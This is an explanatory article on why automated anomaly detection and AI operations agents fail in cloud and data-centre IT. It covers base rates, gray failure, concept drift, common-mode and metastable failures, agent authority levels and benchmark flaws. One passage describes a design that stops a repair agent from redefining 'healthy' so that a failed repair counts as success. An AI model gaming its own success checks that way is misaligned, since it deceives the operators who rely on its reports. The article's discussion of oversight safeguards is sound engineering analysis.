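# Failure modes of automated anomaly detection in critical IT operations

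## What AIOps tools do in cloud and data-centre operations

AIOps is the use of statistics, machine learning or AI agents to monitor, diagnose and repair IT systems. Most of its users are engineers who run online services, such as payment systems, search engines and subscription business software, and the data centres that house them. They usually work to a service-level objective (SLO), a measurable target such as "99.9% of payment requests finish within half a second". An incident is a period in which a service misses such a target or is at real risk of missing one.

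One reason to automate this work is scale. A modern online service consists of many small programs (microservices) that different teams change and release independently, and one customer's click can pass through dozens of them. Cheng, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms*, point out that an operations team can only grow linearly while its workload may grow exponentially. Another reason is speed. Notaro, Cardoso and Gerndt (2021), in *A Survey of AIOps Methods for Failure Management*, write that human intervention typically takes several hours, while an automated system takes minutes.

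Notaro and his co-authors divide the field into failure management, which deals with faults before and after they appear, and resource provisioning, which allocates power, computing time, network bandwidth and memory. Data-centre teams do both. They can run the same kinds of detector on readings from electrical and cooling equipment, such as power draw, air temperature and pump speed, as on readings from servers. Some tools predict failures and act to prevent them. Narya, described in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), does this for virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent.

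### The term and its history

The research firm Gartner coined the word "AIOps", but accounts differ on when. Cheng and colleagues give 2016, as do Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) in their survey of language models in the field, while Notaro and colleagues give 2017. In an April 2017 interview, Gartner (2017) expanded the term as "algorithmic IT operations"; the "AI" did not originally stand for artificial intelligence. Gartner presented AIOps as an outgrowth of "IT operations analytics", the use of big-data tools to monitor availability and performance, and already included machine learning in it. The firm's analyst thought the main obstacle to adoption was separating marketing jargon from actual capability.

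The techniques are much older than the term "AIOps". Notaro and colleagues trace statistical models for finding faults in source code to the mid-1970s and programs that predict failures in running systems to the early 1990s.

BigPanda's *What are event intelligence solutions?* quotes a 2024 Gartner report that replaced Gartner's own label for the products, "AIOps platforms", with "event intelligence solutions". Selector's *Key takeaways from the 2025 Gartner Market Guide for Event Intelligence Solutions* quotes the guide's explanation that vendors had applied the term "AIOps" widely without clearly defining it, leaving customers confused and disillusioned. BigPanda and Selector both sell such products, so neither had an obvious motive to repeat the criticism unless it was already common knowledge. Researchers still use the term "AIOps".

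### Metrics, logs and traces

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. It comes in three main kinds.

A metric is a number measured over time, such as processor load, memory in use, or requests or errors per minute. Metrics are easy to read and to write rules for, but they leave out a lot of detail. For example, a graph of average response time can show that payments slowed down at 14:10, but not which payments were affected or why.

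A log is a stream of text messages that software is programmed to write as it runs. Each line mixes fixed wording with details that vary. Zhang and colleagues give a real example with a timestamp, a severity label, a hardware location code and the words "instruction cache parity error corrected". A parser removes the time and location and keeps the five fixed words as a template. Lines with the same wording are then treated as the same event, whichever machine they came from, so software can count the events and analyse their order. This compression matters because an industrial system can produce petabytes of log lines in a week, according to Cheng and colleagues.

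A trace follows a single request through all the services it touches. Each step, called a span, carries an identifier and a timestamp that a tool can use to rebuild the whole path. A trace can show that a checkout request took 4.2 seconds and spent 3.9 of them waiting for the payment service.

Engineers also use records of recent software releases, configuration changes and old incident tickets. Even with all these sources, the evidence is incomplete. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, averaging hides short spikes, clocks on different machines are out of sync, and sometimes nobody wrote the log message that would have helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot recover information the system never recorded. A tool that lacks this information should request another measurement or report that it cannot tell the remaining explanations apart.

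### One fault, from release to repair

Zhao and colleagues use a payment service as their running example. A new release stores objects in a cache that has no size limit, so memory fills up. The service pauses more and more often to reclaim memory, which slows payment calls. The checkout service's calls time out, and it retries them. The retries add load to the already overloaded payment service, response times climb further, and the payment service eventually misses its service-level objective (SLO).

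The alert sent at this point reports a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. Under the definition Zhao and colleagues adopt, the root cause is the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. The root cause need not be the first event or the component with the most abnormal readings.

They divide the response into six stages. Detection establishes that something is abnormal, when it began and how severe it is. In the payment case, several detectors will probably fire at once, because checkout, payments and the queues behind them slow down together. Triage groups those alerts into one incident, assigns a severity and sends it to the team responsible. Localisation then ranks the possible locations of the cause. This is difficult because retries and queues can make an affected component look more abnormal than the one that started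 the fault, so the checkout service may well top the list. Diagnosis identifies the mechanism, in this case that the new cache never discards anything.

The next stage is repair, which the literature usually calls "mitigation". Restarting the payment service clears its memory and lowers response times temporarily, while rolling back to the previous release removes the leak. The incident isn't over until response times and the backed-up queues have returned to acceptable levels. The last stage is learning, which produces reusable safeguards such as a test for unbounded memory growth or a new monitor on the cache.

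A tool can do well at one stage and badly at the next. If triage sends the payment incident to the network team, even perfect detection is no help. The stages also need different measures. Researchers score detection on precision, recall and delay, localisation on whether the true cause appears among the top few candidates, and repair on recovery time and side effects. A vendor's accuracy figure for one stage therefore doesn't show how well the tool performs at the others.

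### How a detector turns telemetry into an alert

An anomaly detector is a rule or model that scores how far telemetry departs from its baseline for normal behaviour. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector sends an alert to a person or another program.

The oldest kind of anomaly detection is a fixed threshold, such as an alert when the average payment takes longer than 500 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues note that a limit set too low produces false alarms and one set too high misses faults. No single limit suits every hour, either, because a response time that is normal during the Friday evening rush may indicate a problem at four in the morning.

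A seasonal baseline deals with this by separating a metric into a long-term trend, a repeating daily or weekly pattern, and whatever is left over. The detector then scores the leftover part. Cheng and colleagues cite a system at the Chinese company Alibaba that works on this principle, which lets it cope with metrics that follow very different cycles. A simple version of the score is

score = (observed value − expected value) ÷ usual spread

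Suppose the average payment at this time on a Tuesday normally takes 200 milliseconds, with a spread of 20, and the team has set the alert threshold at a score of 3. The leaking release goes live and payment times start to rise.

| Time | Observed (ms) | Expected (ms) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 230 | 200 | 1.5 | No alert |
| 14:05 | 250 | 200 | 2.5 | No alert |
| 14:10 | 270 | 200 | 3.5 | Alert |

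At 14:10 the reading is still well below the fixed limit of 500 milliseconds, so the baseline has warned the team earlier than the fixed limit would have. At four in the morning, when the expected value might be 120 with a spread of 10, a reading of 160 would score 4 and raise an alert, even though it would be unusually good in the afternoon. A threshold of 2 would have caught the leak at 14:05, but it would also raise alerts on many busy afternoons when nothing was wrong.

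More elaborate detectors learn the normal behaviour of many metrics together. Some forecast the next value and base the anomaly score on the gap between the forecast and the actual reading. Others compress a set of metrics into a few numbers, then try to reconstruct the originals. A model trained on ordinary operation reconstructs ordinary combinations of values well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. These detectors can catch unusual combinations of individually normal values. For example, memory use of 80% may be normal at peak traffic, and a low request count may be normal at night, but the two together suggest a memory leak. According to Cheng and colleagues, running a separate detector on each metric and pooling the results performs poorly because it ignores how the metrics depend on each other.

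These models mostly learn without labelled examples of faults, because labels are scarce and experts disagree about what counts as an anomaly. They therefore treat the training data as normal, and if a slow leak was already present when the data was collected, the model learns the leak as part of the normal pattern. A real departure from the usual pattern is also not always an incident. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a service that automatically adds servers, after which the processor load on each one drops.

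Once a parser has reduced log text to templates, a model can learn which events usually follow which. A healthy payment might produce "request received", "card authorised", "order recorded" and "reply sent". After a faulty release, the model may find "request received" three times in a row with no authorisation after it, which is suspicious even though no line contains the word "error". Other log detectors watch for alarming keywords, a jump in how often one template appears, or an unusual wait between two events. Developers reword log messages when they change the code, so a harmless release can register as a burst of unknown events in any of these detectors. This is one form of concept drift, a change in the monitored system that makes what a model learned as normal out of date.

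### Counting the errors

A detector's errors are either false alarms, which are alerts with no fault behind them, or missed detections, which are faults that trigger no alert or trigger one too late to help. Suppose a team checks 1,000 five-minute periods, 20 of which contained a fault, and finds the following.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 15 (correct alerts) | 15 (false alarms) |
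| **No alert** | 5 (missed detections) | 965 (correctly quiet) |

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real faults, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of real faults that raised an alert, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.6 in this example.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all periods it classified correctly, is 98%. A detector that never raised an alert would score the same, because 980 of the 1,000 periods contained no fault. Notaro and colleagues caution that accuracy can mislead in some settings, and fault detection is a clear example because healthy periods vastly outnumber faulty ones.

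Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the team raises it, the detector might send only 16 alerts, 12 of them real, so precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 60%. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with wasting half an hour of an engineer's time, which the detector's scores don't measure.

### From detectors to agents

Zhao and colleagues describe three generations of tools. The first is the detectors above, which turn telemetry into scores. An operator then connects the symptoms and decides what to do.

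The second generation adds a model of which service depends on which. If checkout, payments and a notification service all look abnormal, a tool can follow the calls between them and look for a component that is slow while everything it depends on is healthy. In the running example, this points towards the payment service. The method relies on a complete and current map of dependencies, and it works poorly when the cause lies outside that map, such as a changed setting that no trace records. These tools also follow the same fixed steps for every incident.

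AI agents, the third generation, choose each step based on what they have found so far. An agent is typically a large language model with access to operational tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sketches how an agent should handle a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent retrieves the recent changes, finds out who owns the service, runs a few queries to distinguish between competing explanations, and proposes a repair, such as switching off the new feature. Any change then goes through policy checks and a canary, a release to a small part of the live system where engineers can see and reverse any harm. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a demonstration of the diagnostic steps. An alarm on server errors started the agent, which tested a series of hypotheses and within about four minutes traced the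 errors to a recent code release that had overwhelmed a database's write capacity. This shows that an agent can complete such a diagnosis, but AWS chose the example, and independent tests are needed to measure how often agents get the answer right.

Agents have not replaced the older detectors. Zhao and colleagues found that running language models directly over logs and metrics brings mixed gains at high cost. They recommend using specialised models for constant scoring and reserving language models for interpreting alerts and deciding what to look at next. However capable it is, an agent that starts only when it receives an alert will not investigate a fault the detector misses. Teams can partly make up for this by scheduling an agent to review the logs every day, an option that AWS offers.

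### Authority levels

An AIOps tool's authority level is the strongest action it may take without a new human decision. This is separate from how capable the tool is. Zhao and colleagues grade authority on a five-step scale.

| Level | What the tool may do | What a person does | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data it receives | Interprets the result and acts on it | Scores response time as abnormal |
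| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Selects the evidence and carries out any action | Summarises the incident and suggests a rollback |
| L2, read-only investigator | Run its own series of queries | Approves the conclusions and makes every change | Searches traces and release records, then names the new release |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a specific change and make it after approval | Authorises each change | Prepares the rollback and waits |
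| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and make pre-approved, reversible repairs | Sets the policy in advance and reviews exceptions | Rolls back the release and reports afterwards |

At L3, a person reviews each repair before it happens. At L4, people exercise that judgement when they set the policy, perhaps months earlier, and review an individual repair only if it triggers an exception. Zhao and colleagues therefore attach stronger safeguards to L4, including limits on the permitted actions, canaries, checks that the repair worked, and a kill switch.

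A tool can operate at a high level without being very intelligent. A short script that restarts the payment service whenever memory use passes 90% makes a pre-approved repair without human confirmation, but it can't diagnose anything. In the running example, it would restart the service repeatedly without fixing the leak, and everyone might conclude from the regular dips in response time that the problem was under control.

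In 2023, Cheng and colleagues expected the industry to move to fully automated operations. Research systems have not got that far, since only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had permission to change anything. Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence is fairly strong for tools that read and diagnose but much thinner for tools that alter live systems.

### What the cloud providers sell in late 2026

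Commercial products have moved faster. AWS's product is the Ops Agent, until recently called the DevOps Agent. AWS says it starts investigating as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives, builds its own map of the customer's services and their dependencies, and compares telemetry with recent code and releases to find a root cause. It can also carry out repairs. The agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it, and AWS states that "nothing runs until you approve". Repair with approval is L3 on the scale above. An entry for 25 August 2026 in AWS's *What's new* says that actions that create or modify resources are off by default, so a new installation is read-only and can only investigate, which is L2, until the customer opts in to repairs.

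Microsoft sells two such tools for its Azure cloud. The Azure Copilot Observability Agent correlates signals from applications, infrastructure and other AI agents. Microsoft's *Rethinking cloud operations with agentic observability* (2026) announced its general availability in June 2026. The other tool, the Azure SRE Agent, also makes repairs. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running.) When it became generally available in March 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 of these agents were running on its own services and had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. These figures show heavy use, but not how many repairs failed or made matters worse, or how engineers would have done without the agents.

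Smaller vendors are moving in the same direction. At an AWS conference in December 2026, NeuBird introduced a product that makes an AI agent the incident commander, the role that coordinates the response to an outage. The agent calls in people when human judgement is needed. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that, according to NeuBird's president, some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up. This is a sales pitch, reported by a paid media partner of the event, but it does explain why a shrinking operations team might want the help.

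Azure's SRE Agent has two main settings. In Review mode, it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it, which corresponds to L3. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did. This resembles L4, but L4 assumes a narrow list of reversible repairs, while Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes an agent that can run any action available through Azure's command line. In practice, the range of actions depends on the permissions and per-tool rules that each customer sets. Review mode does not hold back other actions, such as sending emails or posting messages to colleagues, unless the customer adds separate controls.

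Microsoft's default settings for incident response changed during 2026. In March, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default mode for incident response plans. No plan could act with more autonomy than the agent-wide setting allowed, and that was also Review by default. By October, the updated page, Microsoft's *Run Modes*, listed Autonomous as the default for these plans, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans that didn't specify a mode. The page still recommends Review for incidents in production, the live systems that customers use, so a team that wants Review has to check that its plan isn't using the Autonomous default.

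Microsoft also suggests that teams start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. Those approvals are good evidence for switching only if the people clicking "Approve" checked the diagnosis each time.

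## Why some failures can be predicted from theory

A team can predict some of a monitoring tool's failures before installing it, because they follow from arithmetic or from how the tool connects to the system it monitors. Researchers have described five such mechanisms. Real faults are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. A monitor can check something other than what users experience. What counts as normal changes over time. A single fault can take out the monitor along with the service. Automatic recovery can keep an overload going after the original cause is gone.

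### Rare faults and false alarms

The argument about rare faults comes from computer security, where intrusion-detection software searches activity records for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because for each real case there are 9,999 healthy people and the test wrongly flags about 100 of them. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

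The same reasoning gives a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real. Bayes' rule states that

P(fault given alert) = P(fault) × P(alert given fault) ÷ P(alert)

An alert can come from a check made during a fault or from a check on a healthy system, so P(alert) is the sum of two parts. Let b be the base rate (the share of checks that coincide with a fault), r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy checks that raise an alert). Then

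precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When faults are rare, the base rate b is small and 1 − b is close to 1. For even half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate must then be about as low as b.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 metrics every minute, or 14.4 million checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 1,440 false alarms a day. If there are five real faults a day, each visible in one check, and the detector catches 90% of them, it raises 4.5 correct alerts a day on average. Precision is 4.5 ÷ 1,444.5, or about 0.3%, so an engineer would have to open about 320 alerts to find one fault.

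True and false alarms would be equally common if the false-alarm rate fell to 4.5 in 14.4 million, or 1 in 3.2 million. If random variation in the metrics followed a bell curve, the alert threshold of 3 from the payment example would give about 19,000 false alarms a day. A threshold of about 3.7 would give the 1,440, and a threshold of almost 5 would give the rate of 1 in 3.2 million. At that highest threshold, the leaking payment service would trigger no alert until its response time reached about 300 milliseconds, rather than 270. Real metrics also tend to stray from their averages more often than a bell curve predicts, so the threshold might need to be higher still.

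Adding metrics can make this worse. If the company doubles its metrics to 20,000 at the same false-alarm rate, it gets 2,880 false alarms a day. The extra metrics help only if they reveal faults the old ones missed. Axelsson similarly expected the problem to grow because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. Because incidents are rare, Axelsson's formula gives a probability close to 1 that a check with no alarm is harmless, whatever the detection rate. A detector that never raises an alert has high accuracy for the same reason.

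#### Correlated checks and grouped alerts

The calculation so far assumes that each fault shows up in a single check. Axelsson assumed that an average intrusion affects ten records, so two intrusions a day would affect 20 of that day's million records. If a detector flagged all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be.

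Operational faults often affect many checks. If each of the five faults disturbs 20 metrics for half an hour, 3,000 checks a day coincide with a fault. A detector that flags 90% of them produces 2,700 correct alerts alongside about 1,440 false ones, so precision rises to 65%. The detector is no better than before, though, because the engineers still have only five faults to find and it has just reported each one hundreds of times.

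Grouping alerts can reduce false alarms. Suppose the 10,000 metrics belong to 1,000 services with ten metrics each, and the tool notifies an engineer only when at least two metrics of one service are abnormal in the same minute. If false alarms occurred independently in each metric, this rule would cut them from 1,440 a day to fewer than one. In practice, they are often correlated. A flash sale can disturb all ten metrics of a service at once, triggering false alarms that pass the two-metric rule. The rule also misses any fault that appears in only one metric.

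Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this option for security alarms. Waiting delays the response, which matters if the fault is real. Either way, precision per notification, after grouping, is a better figure to ask a vendor for than precision per alert, because it is closer to what the engineer on duty has to deal with.

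### Gray failure

Even an ideal threshold does not help if the readings come from the wrong place. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Azure in which virtual machines had severe network problems, caused, for example, by a driver bug. The program that detected failing machines relied on heartbeats, short regular messages that show a machine is still running. The heartbeats travelled through the host computer by a local route that still worked. The program therefore classified the machines as healthy, and no recovery began until a customer reported the problem.

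Huang and his co-authors define gray failure as a state in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one application using it but healthy to its own monitor. Their model has four cases.

| | Monitor finds no problem | Monitor finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Users find no problem** | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **Users find a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, so recovery can start |

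A fault can move through these cases as it grows. The standard example is a memory leak, which at first does no visible harm, then slows the program for users while its heartbeats continue, and finally crashes it. A monitor that relies on heartbeats registers a failure only at the crash.

Spare equipment can make gray failure more damaging. If a request has to contact m back-end servers, and each connection goes through one of n network switches at random, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is

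1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^m

When a request calls 100 back-end servers through a network with 16 switches, the chance that it crosses any particular switch is 99.8%. One switch that silently drops packets can therefore delay almost every request. If a switch fails completely, the network routes traffic around it, but routing software typically doesn't react to a switch that loses only some packets. Adding more switches creates more places for such a fault to occur.

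A more sophisticated detector trained on the same heartbeats would make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health at once, sending test traffic that resembles what users do, and combining observations from many machines. They don't expect this to close the gap entirely, because a cloud provider can't measure everything that every customer's application experiences, and too much test traffic adds load to an already struggling system. But a team can find many of the gaps in advance by comparing the path of each health check with that of a real request, because a gray failure can go undetected in any component that only the real request uses.

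### Concept drift

A detector can also monitor the right data but compare it with an outdated idea of normal. The basic difficulty, which Schlimmer and Granger (1986) describe in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, is determining whether a failed prediction is due to noise or is the first sign that the underlying concept is changing.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift formally. Let X be the input data, y the answer a model should give, and p(X, y) the probability of each combination. Drift has occurred between two times if p(X, y) differs between them for some X. In monitoring, X is the telemetry and y is whether the service is healthy.

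"Real" drift changes p(y given X), which here is how likely a reading is to indicate a fault. If a team enlarges the payment service's cache, 85% memory use changes from a warning sign to a healthy state. "Virtual" drift changes only p(X), how often each reading occurs. A marketing campaign might make high traffic more common without changing what it implies. When real drift occurs without changing p(X), a tool can't detect it from telemetry alone. It needs feedback on whether its past judgements were right, and few operations teams label enough data to provide that.

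Drift also occurs at different speeds. Gama and colleagues distinguish four patterns, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses. A real fault can produce much the same curve as any of these patterns.

| Pattern | How normal changes | Harmless example | Fault with a similar curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Switches at one moment | A release adds a security check to each payment | A release makes each payment query the database twice |
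| Gradual | Alternates between old and new, with the new taking over | A new version receives a growing share of payments | A defective version receives a growing share |
| Incremental | Moves through many small steps | Response times rise as the customer base grows | A slow memory leak |
| Recurring | Returns to an earlier state | Holiday shopping traffic | A faulty monthly job that overloads the database |

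The survey's example of incremental drift is a sensor that slowly wears out. This is a nuisance that a model predicting product quality in a factory has to adapt to, but for a data-centre team monitoring its cooling, the worn sensor is a fault and should be replaced.

Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can hide a slow fault. Suppose a leak adds 2 milliseconds a day to a payment that normally takes 200, with a spread of 20 and an alert threshold of 3. Each night the detector recalculates the expected value as the average of the previous seven days. That average lags by four days, so the gap between observed and expected stays at 8 milliseconds, and the score, which is the gap divided by the spread, stays at 0.4. After 150 days the average payment takes 500 milliseconds, and the detector has never raised an alert. With this schedule, the leak would have to add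 15 milliseconds a day to reach the threshold.

With a baseline frozen on the first day, the score would have reached 3 on day 30. But the detector would also have raised an alert if the extra milliseconds came from healthy business growth, and it would have continued to raise one every day afterwards.

Some tools retrain only when a second program detects drift. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prepared for the Unknown* with models that forecast computing needs at the bank ING. Their drift detector compares statistical features of the data, such as its variance, between an earlier period and the present. It can detect that the data changed, but not whether a planned upgrade or a fault caused the change. To find out, a team needs information from outside the metric, such as release records. The team can also keep an old baseline running next to the new one and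 check both against a service-level objective that doesn't change with the data.

### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables both a system and the means of noticing or repairing it. A network fault could, for example, take down a payment service and also block the telemetry that would have revealed the problem. The detector would then have no data to score, and would raise no alert unless it treated missing data as abnormal.

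People can easily underestimate how often a service and its monitor will fail together, because they tend to multiply the probabilities as if the failures were independent. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the service's downtime came from network faults that also disabled the monitor, each would still be down 0.1% of the time, but both would be down together for at least 0.01% of the time. That is about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long.

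A shared fault can do more harm when a tool repairs systems as well as monitoring them. A service mesh, for example, is a layer of software that routes traffic between microservices. Zhao and colleagues note that a mesh supplies evidence about requests and can also carry out repairs, such as redirecting traffic, but that its own components can fail. If they do, a tool that depends on the mesh may lose its data about the fault and its means of fixing it at the same time. An AI agent has the same weakness if it has to log in through the identity service that has just gone down.

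*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deploys, monitors and repairs software. Its monitor runs as a controller within Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing applications across a group of machines, and reads the live state of the machines it watches. A fault in Kubernetes could therefore stop the application and the monitor together. The design does guard against a subtler shared fault in the agent's judgement. One part of the agent writes the basic health checks from a human's description of a healthy application, and a separate part makes repairs, so the repairing part can't redefine "healthy" to make a failed repair count as a success.

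The general remedy is to put some of the monitoring outside the system. In the gray-failure model, the monitor is part of the system it observes, and Huang and colleagues propose an additional plane of observation outside the core system. But they still want it connected to the system's internal monitoring or recovery tools, and each connection gives faults another way to spread. A small external program that makes a test payment each minute, and alerts someone by a separate route if it gets no answer, shares fewer parts with the service. It can therefore still work when the main monitoring fails, though it won't diagnose much.

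### Feedback that outlasts its trigger

Sometimes the monitoring works but the recovery causes the damage. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, briefly overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, because people who work on control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well, but he welcomed the attention to them.

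In a hypothetical example from Charapko (2024), a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. After a spike, it gets stuck in overload and recovers only if the normal load falls below 500. A single retry per request is enough to produce this threshold. If the queue grows so long that every request times out and each client then tries once more, the load doubles. The normal 750 requests a second become 1,500, and the total drops below capacity only when the normal load is under 500.

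| Stage | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total | Result at a capacity of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 750 | 0 | 750 | Coping |
| Spike | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | Overloaded |
| Spike over | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | Still overloaded |
| Operators turn users away | 450 | 450 | 900 | Queue drains, retries stop |
| Normal load restored | 750 | 0 | 750 | Coping |

With k retries per request, the service recovers only when

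new requests × (1 + k) < capacity

The limit is 500 with one retry and would fall to 250 with three. In the "spike over" row, customer demand is back to normal, so a tool that searches current readings for an abnormal cause will find an overloaded service but not the spike. The obvious repairs may not help.

Restarting is one such repair. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests from memory lets the system serve 3,000. If a restart empties the cache at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. If its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, the overload continues.

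Failover, which moves work from a failed machine to healthy ones, can spread an overload in a similar way. Four servers that can each handle 1,000 requests a second can share 3,200. If one fails, the other three receive about 1,067 each. An automatic health check may then remove another overloaded server, which leaves two servers with 1,600 each. The gray-failure paper reports a real chain of failures in Azure's storage service. A bug hid the fact that one server was short of space, so the storage manager kept sending it data. The server crashed and rebooted repeatedly until a failure detector removed it from service. This put more load on the remaining servers and caused some of them to fail the same way.

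Whether a system recovers from an overload can depend on a setting that looks harmless, such as the maximum length of its queue. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The simulation raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server recovered when the queue had room for 35 requests, but not when it had room for 150, even in the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation. This is probably because, at 10 requests a second, a request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time its client has given up and sent another. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits only 3.5 seconds, so the answer arrives in time.

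Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Modeling Metastability* that, within a simplified model, a system can have a metastable failure only if it contains a loop of this kind, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. Without a loop, the output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, so the effect of any spike eventually disappears. A loop alone isn't sufficient, since an ordinary queue contains one and still drains. In one of their examples, a system that serves three requests a round recovers from a burst of eight but never from a burst of ten. After the larger burst, it generates three retries every round, as many as it serves, so the queue stays full even if customers send no new requests.

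Engineers can use this to look for potential failures in advance by listing every automatic response that adds load when the system is slow. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to components that each stabilise themselves in a way that destabilises their neighbours. In their retry example, serving new requests before retries can eliminate the failure, as can making clients wait longer after each failed attempt. They also warn that metastable failure doesn't always look like overload. On a large gaming platform, it was a repeated rise and fall in the number of active servers, which a detector that checks only for slow responses could miss.

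### How often each mechanism occurs

None of these calculations contains a measured failure rate. Axelsson acknowledged that the probabilities in his argument were subjective and called for measurements to replace them. Huang and colleagues wrote that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents, but they based this on their experience at Azure and gave no count. The definitions of concept drift and common-mode failure include no frequencies.

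*Metastable Failures in the Wild* notes that Bronson and colleagues called metastable failures common without presenting data. Its search of hundreds of public incident reports found about 20 cases, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, call such failures rare. Both descriptions can be correct, because a rare failure can still account for a large share of the worst outages. Public reports favour outages severe enough to need explaining, so they don't show how often an ordinary service fails this way. That rate depends on local details such as retry settings and spare capacity, so a team that wants to know it has to start with its own incident records.

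## Benchmark tests of anomaly detectors

Researchers can measure some of the error rates that theory does not determine by running detectors on past telemetry in which someone has labelled the abnormal periods, then comparing the output with the labels. By 2022, papers were reporting F1 scores above 0.9 on several popular datasets. Those scores were misleading because many of the datasets were flawed and the usual scoring rule rewarded random guessing. Newer tests fix much of this, and the best detectors perform far worse on them.

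### Flawed test data

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular public datasets, from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and a laboratory that had recorded server metrics. They called a test series trivial if one line of basic code could find its anomalies, for example by flagging any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. One-line rules solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%). In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly changed the reading by many orders of magnitude.

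The 86% overstates what a simple rule would achieve in practice, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series, whereas an operations team has to choose its settings before the fault happens. Even so, passing a test that one line of code can also pass is weak evidence that a complicated detector is better than a simple one.

Some of the labels were also wrong. In one Yahoo series the metric went flat, and the labels marked one part of the flat line as abnormal and an identical part as normal. A detector that flagged both parts would lose points. Other series contained far too many abnormal readings. In a few from NASA, a single anomaly filled more than half of the test data. Many recordings ended with the failure, so a detector that always flagged the last few readings would score well.

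Wu and Keogh offered the UCR Anomaly Archive as a replacement. Each of its 250 series contains exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos objected that nearly all real recordings contain more than one anomaly, that many of the archive's anomalies were artificial, and that other odd-looking stretches were not labeled. They also defended including easy anomalies in benchmarks, because users would want to know if a sophisticated detector misses a spike that one line of code can find.

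### Point adjustment

Point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, distorted benchmark results more than flaws in the data did. If a detector flags any point in an abnormal stretch, the rule counts every point in that stretch as detected. They proposed it because an incident usually lasts for many readings and one alert is enough to make an engineer look. But false alarms are still counted one point at a time, so a single lucky guess can outweigh dozens of wrong ones.

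Take a recording of 10,000 points with five abnormal stretches of 100 points each, and a "detector" that flags 5% of points at random. The chance that it flags at least one point in a given stretch is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

On average, it gets the following results.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal points credited | 25 | 497 |
| Abnormal points missed | 475 | 3 |
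| Normal points flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Precision | 5% | 51% |
| Recall | 5% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.675 |

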